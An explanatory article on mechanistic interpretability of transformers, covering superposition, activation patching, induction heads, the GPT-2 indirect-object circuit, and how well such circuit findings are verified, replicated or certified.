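# Can circuits inside transformers be identified and certified despite superposition?

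## What are circuits and superposition, and what would count as certifying a circuit?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Its designers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the procedure the network uses to predict the next word of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that procedure from the network's internals. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

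Researchers usually explain a network's behavior in terms of *circuits*. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that its discoverers say carries out a particular computation, such as copying a repeated phrase, which induction heads do. The support for such claims varies widely, from experiments that switch components off and observe how the output changes to mathematical proofs. A large obstacle to establishing these claims is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, because one component may then serve many computations at once.

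### One token through a small transformer

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical circuit small enough to follow completely. The model has to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize".

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector, called the embedding, for each of the two tokens. The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In real models, this vector has hundreds to tens of thousands of entries.

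Each layer has two parts. *Attention heads* move information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head computes a weight for every position it can read from, takes the weighted sum of what it reads, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the residual stream at the current position. In the example, head 0 of layer 0 puts its weight on the previous token, so it copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". The residual stream at that position now carries both words.

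The other part, the feed-forward layer or MLP, processes each position separately. Each of its hidden units, called *MLP neurons*, takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Neuron 42 of layer 1 responds to the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace", and the vector it adds raises the score of "Prize". A final matrix converts the residual stream into one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and these logits determine the model's probabilities.

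Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream before the layer and h″ is the stream after it. Every step adds to the stream, so the final vector is the embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs wrote, and we can ask what each of them contributed. The contributions are not independent, because later components read what earlier ones wrote, so a circuit is a graph. In the example, the nodes are the head and the neuron, and the edges run from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, from "Peace" to the neuron, and from the neuron to the output.

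### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers often model it as a direction in activation space, the space of all values that a layer's vector can take. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define and considered three working definitions without settling on one. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing a feature should change the behaviour associated with it.

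Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated features, such as poetry and dice in one vision model. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent. The rest may not all be polysemantic, since some may follow no describable pattern.

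A *distributed representation* spreads over many components. Olah (2023) distinguishes two kinds in *Distributed Representations*, using coloured shapes as an example. In the first, which Olah calls composition, a network could have one neuron for "green" and another for "square". A green square activates both, but each neuron has a single meaning. The second is superposition in its extreme form. Four on/off neurons could give each of sixteen colour-and-shape pairs its own pattern, with no single neuron standing for a colour or a shape.

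In superposition, a network represents more features than its space has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some features' directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a single decoder recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. Its smallest example stores two features in one number. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive number means the first is present and a negative number means the second is. If both occur together, the number is zero and the decoder wrongly treats both as absent. This error is called *interference*, and it matters little when the features are rare.

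Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. If two neurons each represent one feature, rotating the code by 45 degrees gives the first feature the coordinates (0.71, 0.71) and the second (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron now responds to both features. The two directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back recovers both features exactly. There is no superposition because there are as many dimensions as features. The essay on polysemanticity gives a second example, a network that multiplies two numbers using the identity xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find a neuron that responds to both and may call it polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions.

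A suitable rotation can separate the features in the first kind of case, but no rotation can give every feature its own axis when there are more features than dimensions. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not establish it. But there is a good reason to expect it. An MLP typically has four neurons for each dimension of the residual stream, so Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

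### Ablation and activation patching

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. In the "Nobel Peace" model, a researcher could replace the output of head 0 with zeros. If the logit of "Prize" falls, the head mattered. But zero is arbitrary and may put later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt, such as "Garden Table". *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation, done properly, averages the effects of inserting many different activations.

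Both methods remove only the information that varies across the prompts, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. If every prompt in the set began with "Nobel", the average output of head 0 would still carry "Nobel", and mean ablation would leave the head's contribution intact.

*Activation patching* means running a model on one prompt while replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. Inserting activations from "Garden Table" into a run on "Nobel Peace" shows which components are necessary, in this case the two embeddings, the head and the neuron. Inserting activations from "Nobel Peace" into a run on "Garden Table" shows which components are sufficient. The neuron's output alone restores "Prize" because it already reflects everything upstream, so an experimenter who patched only in this second direction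 would miss the head.

The choice of the other prompt also determines what the experiment can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, one prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that handle the language. The experiment misses components that behave the same on both prompts, no matter how much the answer depends on them.

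### Five claims about a circuit

Researchers use these tools to make claims of quite different strength. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the field often describes its findings in language that would require a stronger kind of evidence. For circuits, it helps to distinguish five claims.

The weakest claim is that someone has *located* a component that matters. The evidence is that changing the component changes the behaviour on stated prompts. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. If overwriting a layer's activations makes a model refuse, a researcher may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will hold up against new jailbreaks. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because when either of two heads is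 enough for a task, knocking them out one at a time has no effect and the experimenter misses both.

To have *identified the algorithm* is to know what the located parts compute. Suppose one account says that head 0 copies whatever token came before, while a rival says that it detects "Nobel" specifically and sends a signal that the neuron combines with "Peace". Both accounts fit every ablation on "Nobel Peace". To tell them apart, we need to check an intermediate value, namely whether the head carries "Garden" forward on "Garden Table". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. Even matching steps rule out only the rivals that the available interventions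 can distinguish from the explanation.

Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position* that "Validation is not identification." They want authors to state the assumptions needed to infer identification from validation, for instance that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Their larger audit, of thirty papers, also reported no such sections, but it was based on titles and abstracts, so it is poor evidence about what the full papers contain.

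An account is *verified* when it has passed interventions on a sample of inputs. The standard test keeps the proposed circuit, ablates everything else and measures *faithfulness*, how closely the remainder reproduces the whole model's behaviour. For the much-studied sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the measure is

faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's logit for "Mary" − its logit for "John") ÷ (the same difference in the full model)

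averaged over many such sentences. A score near 100 means that the circuit preserves the model's preference for the right name. It does not establish the algorithm, and it does not cover sentences outside the sample. It also depends on how the tester ablates. Miller and colleagues list six separate choices, from the replacement value to the token positions, and among seven published studies they found no two that had made the same ones.

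A *certified* claim replaces the sample with a proof over a stated set. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove for vision models statements of the form

‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where Z might contain all images within a small distance of some given images, and δ is the permitted error. The guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, but only those in Z. Other certificates concern something else entirely. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, that a component's place in or out of the circuit stays the same when someone adds, removes or swaps up to a fixed number of examples in the dataset used to find it. A circuit could have that certificate and still be the wrong explanation.

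Proving that a circuit agrees with a network on every input may not show how the network computes its output. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and always outputs x₂. One component computes x₂ directly. Two others compute x₁ and the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. Taking the exclusive-or of those two results also gives x₂. Both circuits match the network on all four inputs, and neither has an unnecessary part. A proof of agreement therefore certifies both, although they compute x₂ differently.

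Finally, someone may claim that circuit evidence *helps an audit*. Supporting this claim requires evidence that auditors reach better conclusions with the circuit than without it, and that a second competent analyst would find the same circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested the second requirement on GPT-2 small and the John-and-Mary task, converting each discovered circuit into a statement of the kind that the EU AI Act requires in technical documentation. Across 7,561 combinations of defensible settings that produced a statement, 73.2% of pairs disagreed. Much of the disagreement was about circuit size, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed when size was held fixed and left out of the statement. This result covers one small model and one task, and it counts against filing circuits as documentation more than against using them as leads. A component that has only been located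 can still help an auditor if it suggests a behavioural test that nobody had thought to run. Certifying that a capability is absent is far more demanding, because finding a circuit for one route to a behaviour does not rule out another route.

Superposition most directly complicates location and identification. If neuron 42 also helps recognise chemical formulas, ablating it disturbs both computations, and on a prompt that involves both, the experimenter cannot tell which loss changed the output. Recognising "Nobel Peace" may also be spread over fifty neurons, each of which shows little effect by itself. Identification is harder because the neuron's activation no longer reveals which feature was present, and because interference adds terms to the computation that the proposed algorithm does not contain. Tests and proofs that compare only outputs avoid this problem because they assign no meaning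 to the parts, but an explanation must. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that trained networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser ones. If so, the units in which the algorithm looks simple belong to the simulated network, and a boundary drawn around whole heads and neurons of the real one will cut across them.

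## How do induction heads work, and how well has the finding been replicated?

Induction heads are the best-replicated circuit in transformers, and one of the few cases where whole attention heads seem to be sensible units of analysis. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found them in a two-layer model that had attention heads but no MLPs. An induction head completes repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the logit of B. The rule does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works even on pairs that never occurred together in training.

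### The two heads at work on A B C A B

Suppose a model has read A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. C came after B the first time, so the model should now predict C. To do this, it has to move information from position 3, which holds C, to the current position, which holds B. Because the embedding of C contains no information about the B before it, the model uses two heads in successive layers to do this.

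The first-layer head is a *previous-token head*, like head 0 in the "Nobel Peace" example. It adds a transformed copy of each token to the stream at the next position, so the stream at position 3 represents both C and the fact that B came just before it.

The induction head is in the second layer. Every attention head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* for each position. The head attends from the current position to the positions whose keys match the current query, and copies information from their values to the current position. In the induction head, the query at position 5 represents B. Each key represents the token *before* its position, so only the key at position 3 matches. The value at position 3 represents C, so the head raises the logit of C.

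| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Added by the previous-token head | nothing useful | A | B | C | A |
| Match with the query at position 5 (B) | no | no | yes | no | no |

If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a marker at the start of the text and does nothing. One-layer models never form induction heads, because a single layer cannot build the shifted keys. Heads in one-layer models also copy, but they rely on learned statistics about which tokens plausibly follow others.

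### The circuit in matrices

Elhage and colleagues describe each head by two matrices. The query-key matrix W_QK determines how strongly position i attends to position j, and the output-value matrix W_OV determines what the head writes when it attends there. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, then, leaving out some rescaling,

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

A softmax turns the scores into the attention weights aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to 1. W_QK is the product of the two matrices that produce queries and keys (W_QᵀW_K). W_OV is the product of the matrix that produces values and the one that writes the result back to the stream (W_O W_V).

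Let eⱼ be the embedding of the token at position j. If the previous-token head attends only to the previous position, the second layer reads

xⱼ = eⱼ + W_OV^prev eⱼ₋₁

We can substitute this into the key side of the induction head's score. Keeping only the current token's embedding on the query side gives

score(i, j) = eᵢᵀ W_QK^ind eⱼ + eᵢᵀ (W_QK^ind W_OV^prev) eⱼ₋₁

The first term compares the current token with the token at j. The second compares the current token with the token before j, which are both B when i = 5 and j = 3. The circuit performs induction if the second term is large whenever the two tokens it compares are the same.

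This way of connecting two heads is *K-composition*, because the earlier head's output enters the later head's key. In Q-composition it enters the query, and in V-composition it enters the value, so that information travels in two hops. To measure K-composition, Elhage and colleagues divide the size of the product by the sizes of its factors,

‖W_QK^ind W_OV^prev‖ ÷ (‖W_QK^ind‖ × ‖W_OV^prev‖)

and subtract the value expected for random matrices. The size ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

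Copying depends on the OV matrix, W_OV^ind. When the head attends to position j, it changes the logits by W_U W_OV^ind eⱼ, where W_U is the final matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. The head copies if this change raises the logit of the token at j relative to the others.

Both properties can be checked in the weights. A positive eigenvalue of the copying matrix means, roughly, that some group of tokens raises its own logits. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. The researchers chose these heads for their strong composition, which does not imply positive eigenvalues, so the check could have failed. The result is good evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it reads.

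Elhage and colleagues originally found that the induction heads composed with only one first-layer head, but they later discovered a bug in their code. The corrected analysis shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even the model in which they discovered the circuit contained more than the minimal version.

Transformers can also form induction heads through Q-composition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this in GPT-2, which adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. In the sequence A B C A B, an earlier head attends from the second B, at position 5, to the first B, at position 2, and copies the position rather than the token. The induction head shifts "2" to "3" and attends to C. The standard circuit produces the same attention, so a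 researcher cannot tell which algorithm a head uses from where it attends.

### How complete is the simple account?

*Causal scrubbing* tests an account of a circuit as a whole. The experimenter lists the paths through the network that matter according to the account and feeds unrelated text to every other path. If the account is complete, the model should predict about as well as before. This amounts to resample ablation of everything the account leaves out, including parts of individual heads.

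Researchers applied the method to a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads. They scored the model only after tokens where induction tends to help. Its loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, was 0.160. When the induction heads received an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The score for an account is therefore

loss recovered = 100 × (0.213 − loss under the test) ÷ (0.213 − 0.160)

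In the simple account, an induction head's values and queries come from token embeddings alone, and its keys come only from the previous-token head attending one position back. Tested together, these three claims recovered 35% of the loss. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries only 51%. The researchers then extended the account step by step.

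| Account | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple account | 35% |
| Adds all first-layer heads, with attention weights from an unrelated text | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Treats three heads that attend to copies of the current token as if they attended to the token itself | 86% |
| Allows for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after quotation marks or "a" | 89% |

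An alternative that let the previous-token head and those three other heads run normally recovered 91%, but it explained less because it did not specify what the heads were doing.

The second extension probably means that the head matches on more than one token. In a passage about a family called Dursley, which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", a repeated "D urs" is better evidence for "ley" than a repeated "urs" alone. Match-and-copy is therefore a fair description of what these heads do, but the two-head circuit is a badly incomplete description of how this model does it. The percentages come from one small model, and they are not shares of a mechanism, since a score can be negative or exceed 100.

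### Finding induction heads in other models

In models with MLPs, the eigenvalue analysis becomes much harder, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by behaviour instead. They test heads on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time (*prefix matching*), and its output must raise that token's logit (*copying*). The tokens are random so that a head can't attend to the right one merely because it is a plausible continuation, as it could in ordinary text. Heads fall on a continuum under this test, with a clear group far above chance.

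Later studies often measure only prefix matching. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) repeated sequences of 50 random tokens four times. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, gave at least 0.3 of their attention to the expected positions, and some gave up to 0.98. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but *lower* the logit of the token they attend to. Studies that measure only prefix matching would count these as induction heads too.

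*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) makes the widest recent comparison. Xu used 2,000 test sequences in which a random pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end. Xu selected heads that gave the position of B at least 50 times as much attention as an average position, then removed them all at once. As a control, Xu removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. Pythia and OLMo are families of open models built for research, and OLMoE is a version of OLMo that uses only about a seventh of its parameters on each token.

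| Model | Induction heads | All heads | Accuracy before | After removing the selected heads | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 124M parameters | 3–6 | 144 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 384 | 3.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

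In the GPT-2 style model, the ablation removed six heads chosen by a different criterion, three of which were previous-token heads. Removing any one of these previous-token heads lowered performance by at most one percentage point, while removing any one of the three induction heads lowered it by five to ten.

Induction heads clearly exist in all five models, which differ in architecture and training data. They also form at similar points in training: Olsson and colleagues saw them form roughly 1–2% of the way through the training of large models, and Xu estimates that they formed within the first 0.3–2.1% in the three largest models. In the GPT-2 style model, the same five heads passed the threshold before and after a switch to a different collection of web text.

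The reported sizes are less certain. In Pythia 1B, three heads account for 94% of the effect, but removing it completely takes eleven, so the size of the circuit depends on the threshold. Most of the models could also barely do the task even before any heads were removed. OLMo 1B's accuracy was 1%, or 20 of 2,000 sequences, and removing three heads reduced this to one sequence. In OLMoE, removing random heads did nearly as much damage as removing the chosen ones, although on ordinary web text the chosen heads had 7.5 times the effect of random ones.

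Xu also removed the previous-token heads, eight or nine per model in the three largest models. Accuracy on the induction task fell to zero in two of them and to 0.30% in OLMoE, as expected if the task depends on the two-head circuit. The control is weak because Xu lists the same control figures as for the induction heads, although this experiment removed more heads, some of them from different layers.

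### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Whether induction heads exist and how much they explain are separate questions. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use what it has read earlier in the same text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Their evidence came from 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and they graded it themselves. In the table, "some" and "most" refer to how much of in-context learning the evidence attributes to induction heads. A cell with neither word applies to both claims.

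| Line of evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Some: strong, causal. Most: medium, causal | No experiment |
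| The same heads also perform more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The mechanism implies that they should help | Some: strong, mechanistic. Most: weak, mechanistic | Some: strong, mechanistic | Some: medium, mechanistic |
| Large models resemble small ones in these measurements | – | – | Analogy |

Induction heads formed in the same narrow window early in training when in-context learning rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). One-layer models showed neither change. But the model might learn then to connect heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. For the large models, the researchers also had only about 15 snapshots of training, so events that look simultaneous may not have been.

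To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture so that each key could blend the current token's key with the previous one:

kⱼ ← s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With this change, a single layer can perform induction. As expected, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than they did without the change. This supports the hypothesis, but the change also gives every head easy access to the previous token, which could help with other computations.

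The strongest evidence came from ablations in small models without MLPs, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no such ablations for their full-scale models, so the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models rested on correlation and analogy.

For those models, they gave examples instead. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the matching word when translating between English, French and German. Another, shown lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category. These heads seem to match tokens with similar meanings as well as identical ones. However, the translation head had a copying score of only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally, and later layers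 probably process its output.

Crosbie and Shutova ran ablations on larger models. They tested *few-shot learning*, in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task, followed by a new case. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Removing the 1% of heads that scored highest on prefix matching, about ten heads, lowered its accuracy to 59.7%, not far above chance. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 85.9%. In the larger InternLM2-20B, removing the top-scoring heads lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 73.4%, while removing random heads lowered it to 86.9%.

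They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. This lowered performance about as much as removing the heads in Llama-3-8B, and often more in InternLM2-20B. In another set of tasks, the model had to classify word pairs by category, such as fruit followed by animal. The examples never included the pair being tested, so the model could not find the answer by literal copying. With five examples, removing 1% of the heads still lowered Llama-3-8B's performance by between 11 and 12.5 percentage points.

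These results appear to settle the matter in favour of induction heads. But Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, point to a confound, which is another type of head that tends to resemble them. A *function-vector head* carries a compact representation of the task itself. Suppose the examples in the prompt pair words with their opposites. The experimenter averages a head's output over many such prompts, then inserts the average into a prompt where the answers are shuffled. If the correct opposite becomes more likely, the head was carrying the task. Its score is

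S = p(correct answer, with the average inserted) − p(correct answer, without it)

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Yet in most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing the top induction heads is therefore likely to remove some heads that also carry information about the task.

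Yin and Steinhardt found that in models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Accuracy fell substantially when they instead removed function-vector heads and spared the top induction heads. The two types of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

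The result reverses on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this difference more than function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. So most of the disagreement comes from using "in-context learning" in two senses. Olsson and colleagues had already found in 2022 that their score was nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model is surely much better at learning tasks from examples, so the score must be measuring something else.

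Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy in their ablations, but they did not spare function-vector heads. Their blocking experiment has the same problem. It cut off attention to the labels in the examples, so a head that works out the task from those labels would also lose its input. However, Yin and Steinhardt did not test either of Crosbie and Shutova's models, and tasks with meaningless labels such as "Foo" may depend more on copying than ordinary language tasks do. An experiment that used those tasks and spared function-vector heads would be more informative than either study alone.

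Current evidence supports the view that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in small attention-only models and contribute to predicting later tokens in larger ones. It does not support the claim that they drive most few-shot learning in large models, though they may still matter for how that ability develops. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads behave as induction heads earlier in training, while no head changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction helps the model learn the more complex mechanism, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

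### Differences and compensation between heads

A model usually has several induction heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied transformers trained on synthetic data and found that these heads are diverse and that their contributions are additive. The researchers also held chosen activations fixed throughout training to see what could still develop. They identified three subcircuits that interact to form induction heads, and this interaction helps explain why the heads appear so suddenly.

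Other models distribute induction across heads differently. According to Xu, two very selective heads account for nearly all of the effect in OLMo 1B, while in Pythia 1B some of it comes from heads that also attend strongly to the first token of the text. One such head in Pythia 410M gives the first token 287 times the attention of an average position, and the induction target 124 times. Removing this head alone halves accuracy on the induction task, though classifying heads by their main function would not have labeled it an induction head.

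Removing several heads together can also lower performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. Xu trained a small model on children's stories with a secret code inserted for the model to recall later. Four heads attended back to the code, much as induction heads attend to an earlier token. Removing them one at a time lowered recall by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, a total of 36.6, but removing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points. When one head is missing, the others evidently make up for part of the loss, as backup heads do in larger circuits. Five more copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, learned the task with different sets of heads, so a list of heads from one training run may not apply to another.

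Heads can also suppress induction. In Pythia 1B, Xu removed eleven random heads from the layers that contain induction heads, and repeated this with nine different draws. Accuracy, normally 4.05%, ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%. Some of the removed heads had presumably been suppressing the correct answer, but testing the most likely candidates on their own did not reproduce the largest rise. A single random control can therefore be misleading, and Xu's main comparisons use only one for each model.

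### Why this circuit is unusually easy to isolate

Induction heads are easier to study than most of what a transformer does. Researchers can test them with repeated random tokens, which requires no knowledge of language and works on any model. They also know the correct intermediate step in advance, namely which position the head should attend to. For most behaviours, nobody can write down the correct intermediate values before examining the network.

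Once the attention weights are fixed, an attention-only model is linear, so researchers can multiply its matrices together and follow each path from input token to output logit. Copying maps a token to itself, so the signs of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues can reveal it. Each head also reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so one head can pass information to another with little interference from the rest.

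MLPs lack these advantages. They contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and researchers cannot simply multiply matrices through them because they are nonlinear. This already limits what is known about the more abstract induction heads. Olsson and colleagues showed where the translation head attends, but they could not reverse engineer how it recognises that two words in different languages match.

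## How are larger circuits found, and do the results hold up under testing?

For behaviours more complex than induction, researchers have to discover the intermediate steps as well as the components. The best-known attempt is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small completes the John-and-Mary sentences and assigned 26 of the model's 144 attention heads to a circuit. Other researchers have since used this circuit to develop automated search methods and to question whether circuit results are reliable.

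### The indirect-object circuit

*Indirect object identification* is the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. On average, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher, a difference that makes the correct name about 35 times as likely.

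A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To find out whether the model does this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using *path patching*. Ordinary activation patching changes what every later component reads, so it mixes a head's direct effect on the logits with its effects through other heads. Path patching isolates one route:

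1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give one head its output from the other version and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Record what a chosen target, such as another head's query, would now receive.
3. Run the original sentence a last time, changing only that target, and measure the logit difference.

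Three heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the correct name's logit directly. These *name mover heads* gave an average of 59% of their attention to "Mary". They also copy names in general. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, the name ranked among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They patched the routes into the name movers' queries and found four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject), which reduce the name movers' attention to "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on information that earlier heads write at the second "John". The full circuit has seven classes of heads.

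| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record where it was |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and record the same thing |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Attend from the last token to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
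| Name mover | 3 | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

One of the duplicate-token heads and two of the induction heads fit these descriptions only loosely. On random tokens, the induction heads predict the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, but in this circuit later heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John". A head's behaviour on a standard test is therefore not enough to determine what it does in a particular circuit.

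Wang and colleagues also examined what the S-inhibition heads write. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the names, their order, or both were different. The results fit a simple formula, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the signal gives the original position of the repeated name and −1 if it gives the other name's position. The variable t is 1 if the signal identifies the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. When both signals are reversed, the formula predicts −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John". The heads evidently pass on both where the repeated name first appeared and which name it was, and the position matters more. This is better evidence for the algorithm than an ablation, because it tests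 an intermediate value.

Wang and colleagues' account covers only attention heads. The model could still do the task with any one MLP after the first layer removed, but not with all of them removed. They did not work out what these MLPs contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit C in a model M. F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is mean-ablated, meaning its activations are replaced with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The symbol \ means "without".

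*Faithfulness* requires that |F(M) − F(C)| be small.

*Completeness* requires that |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| be small for every set K of components in C.

*Minimality* requires that for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The full model's average logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, at 3.10. As a percentage, its faithfulness is

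100 × 3.10 ÷ 3.56 = 87

Completeness tests for missing parts that faithfulness does not detect. Suppose a model has two parallel mechanisms, each sufficient for the task, and a researcher finds only one. That circuit is perfectly faithful. But if we remove its components from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model can still do the task using the other mechanism.

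Checking every set K is infeasible, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model stayed close. But a greedy search for bad cases found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the completeness criterion. The sets found by the greedy search mix heads from several classes in ways that the researchers could not interpret.

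The circuit does better on minimality. Every component had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of the set K. This is a lenient standard because K can differ for each component.

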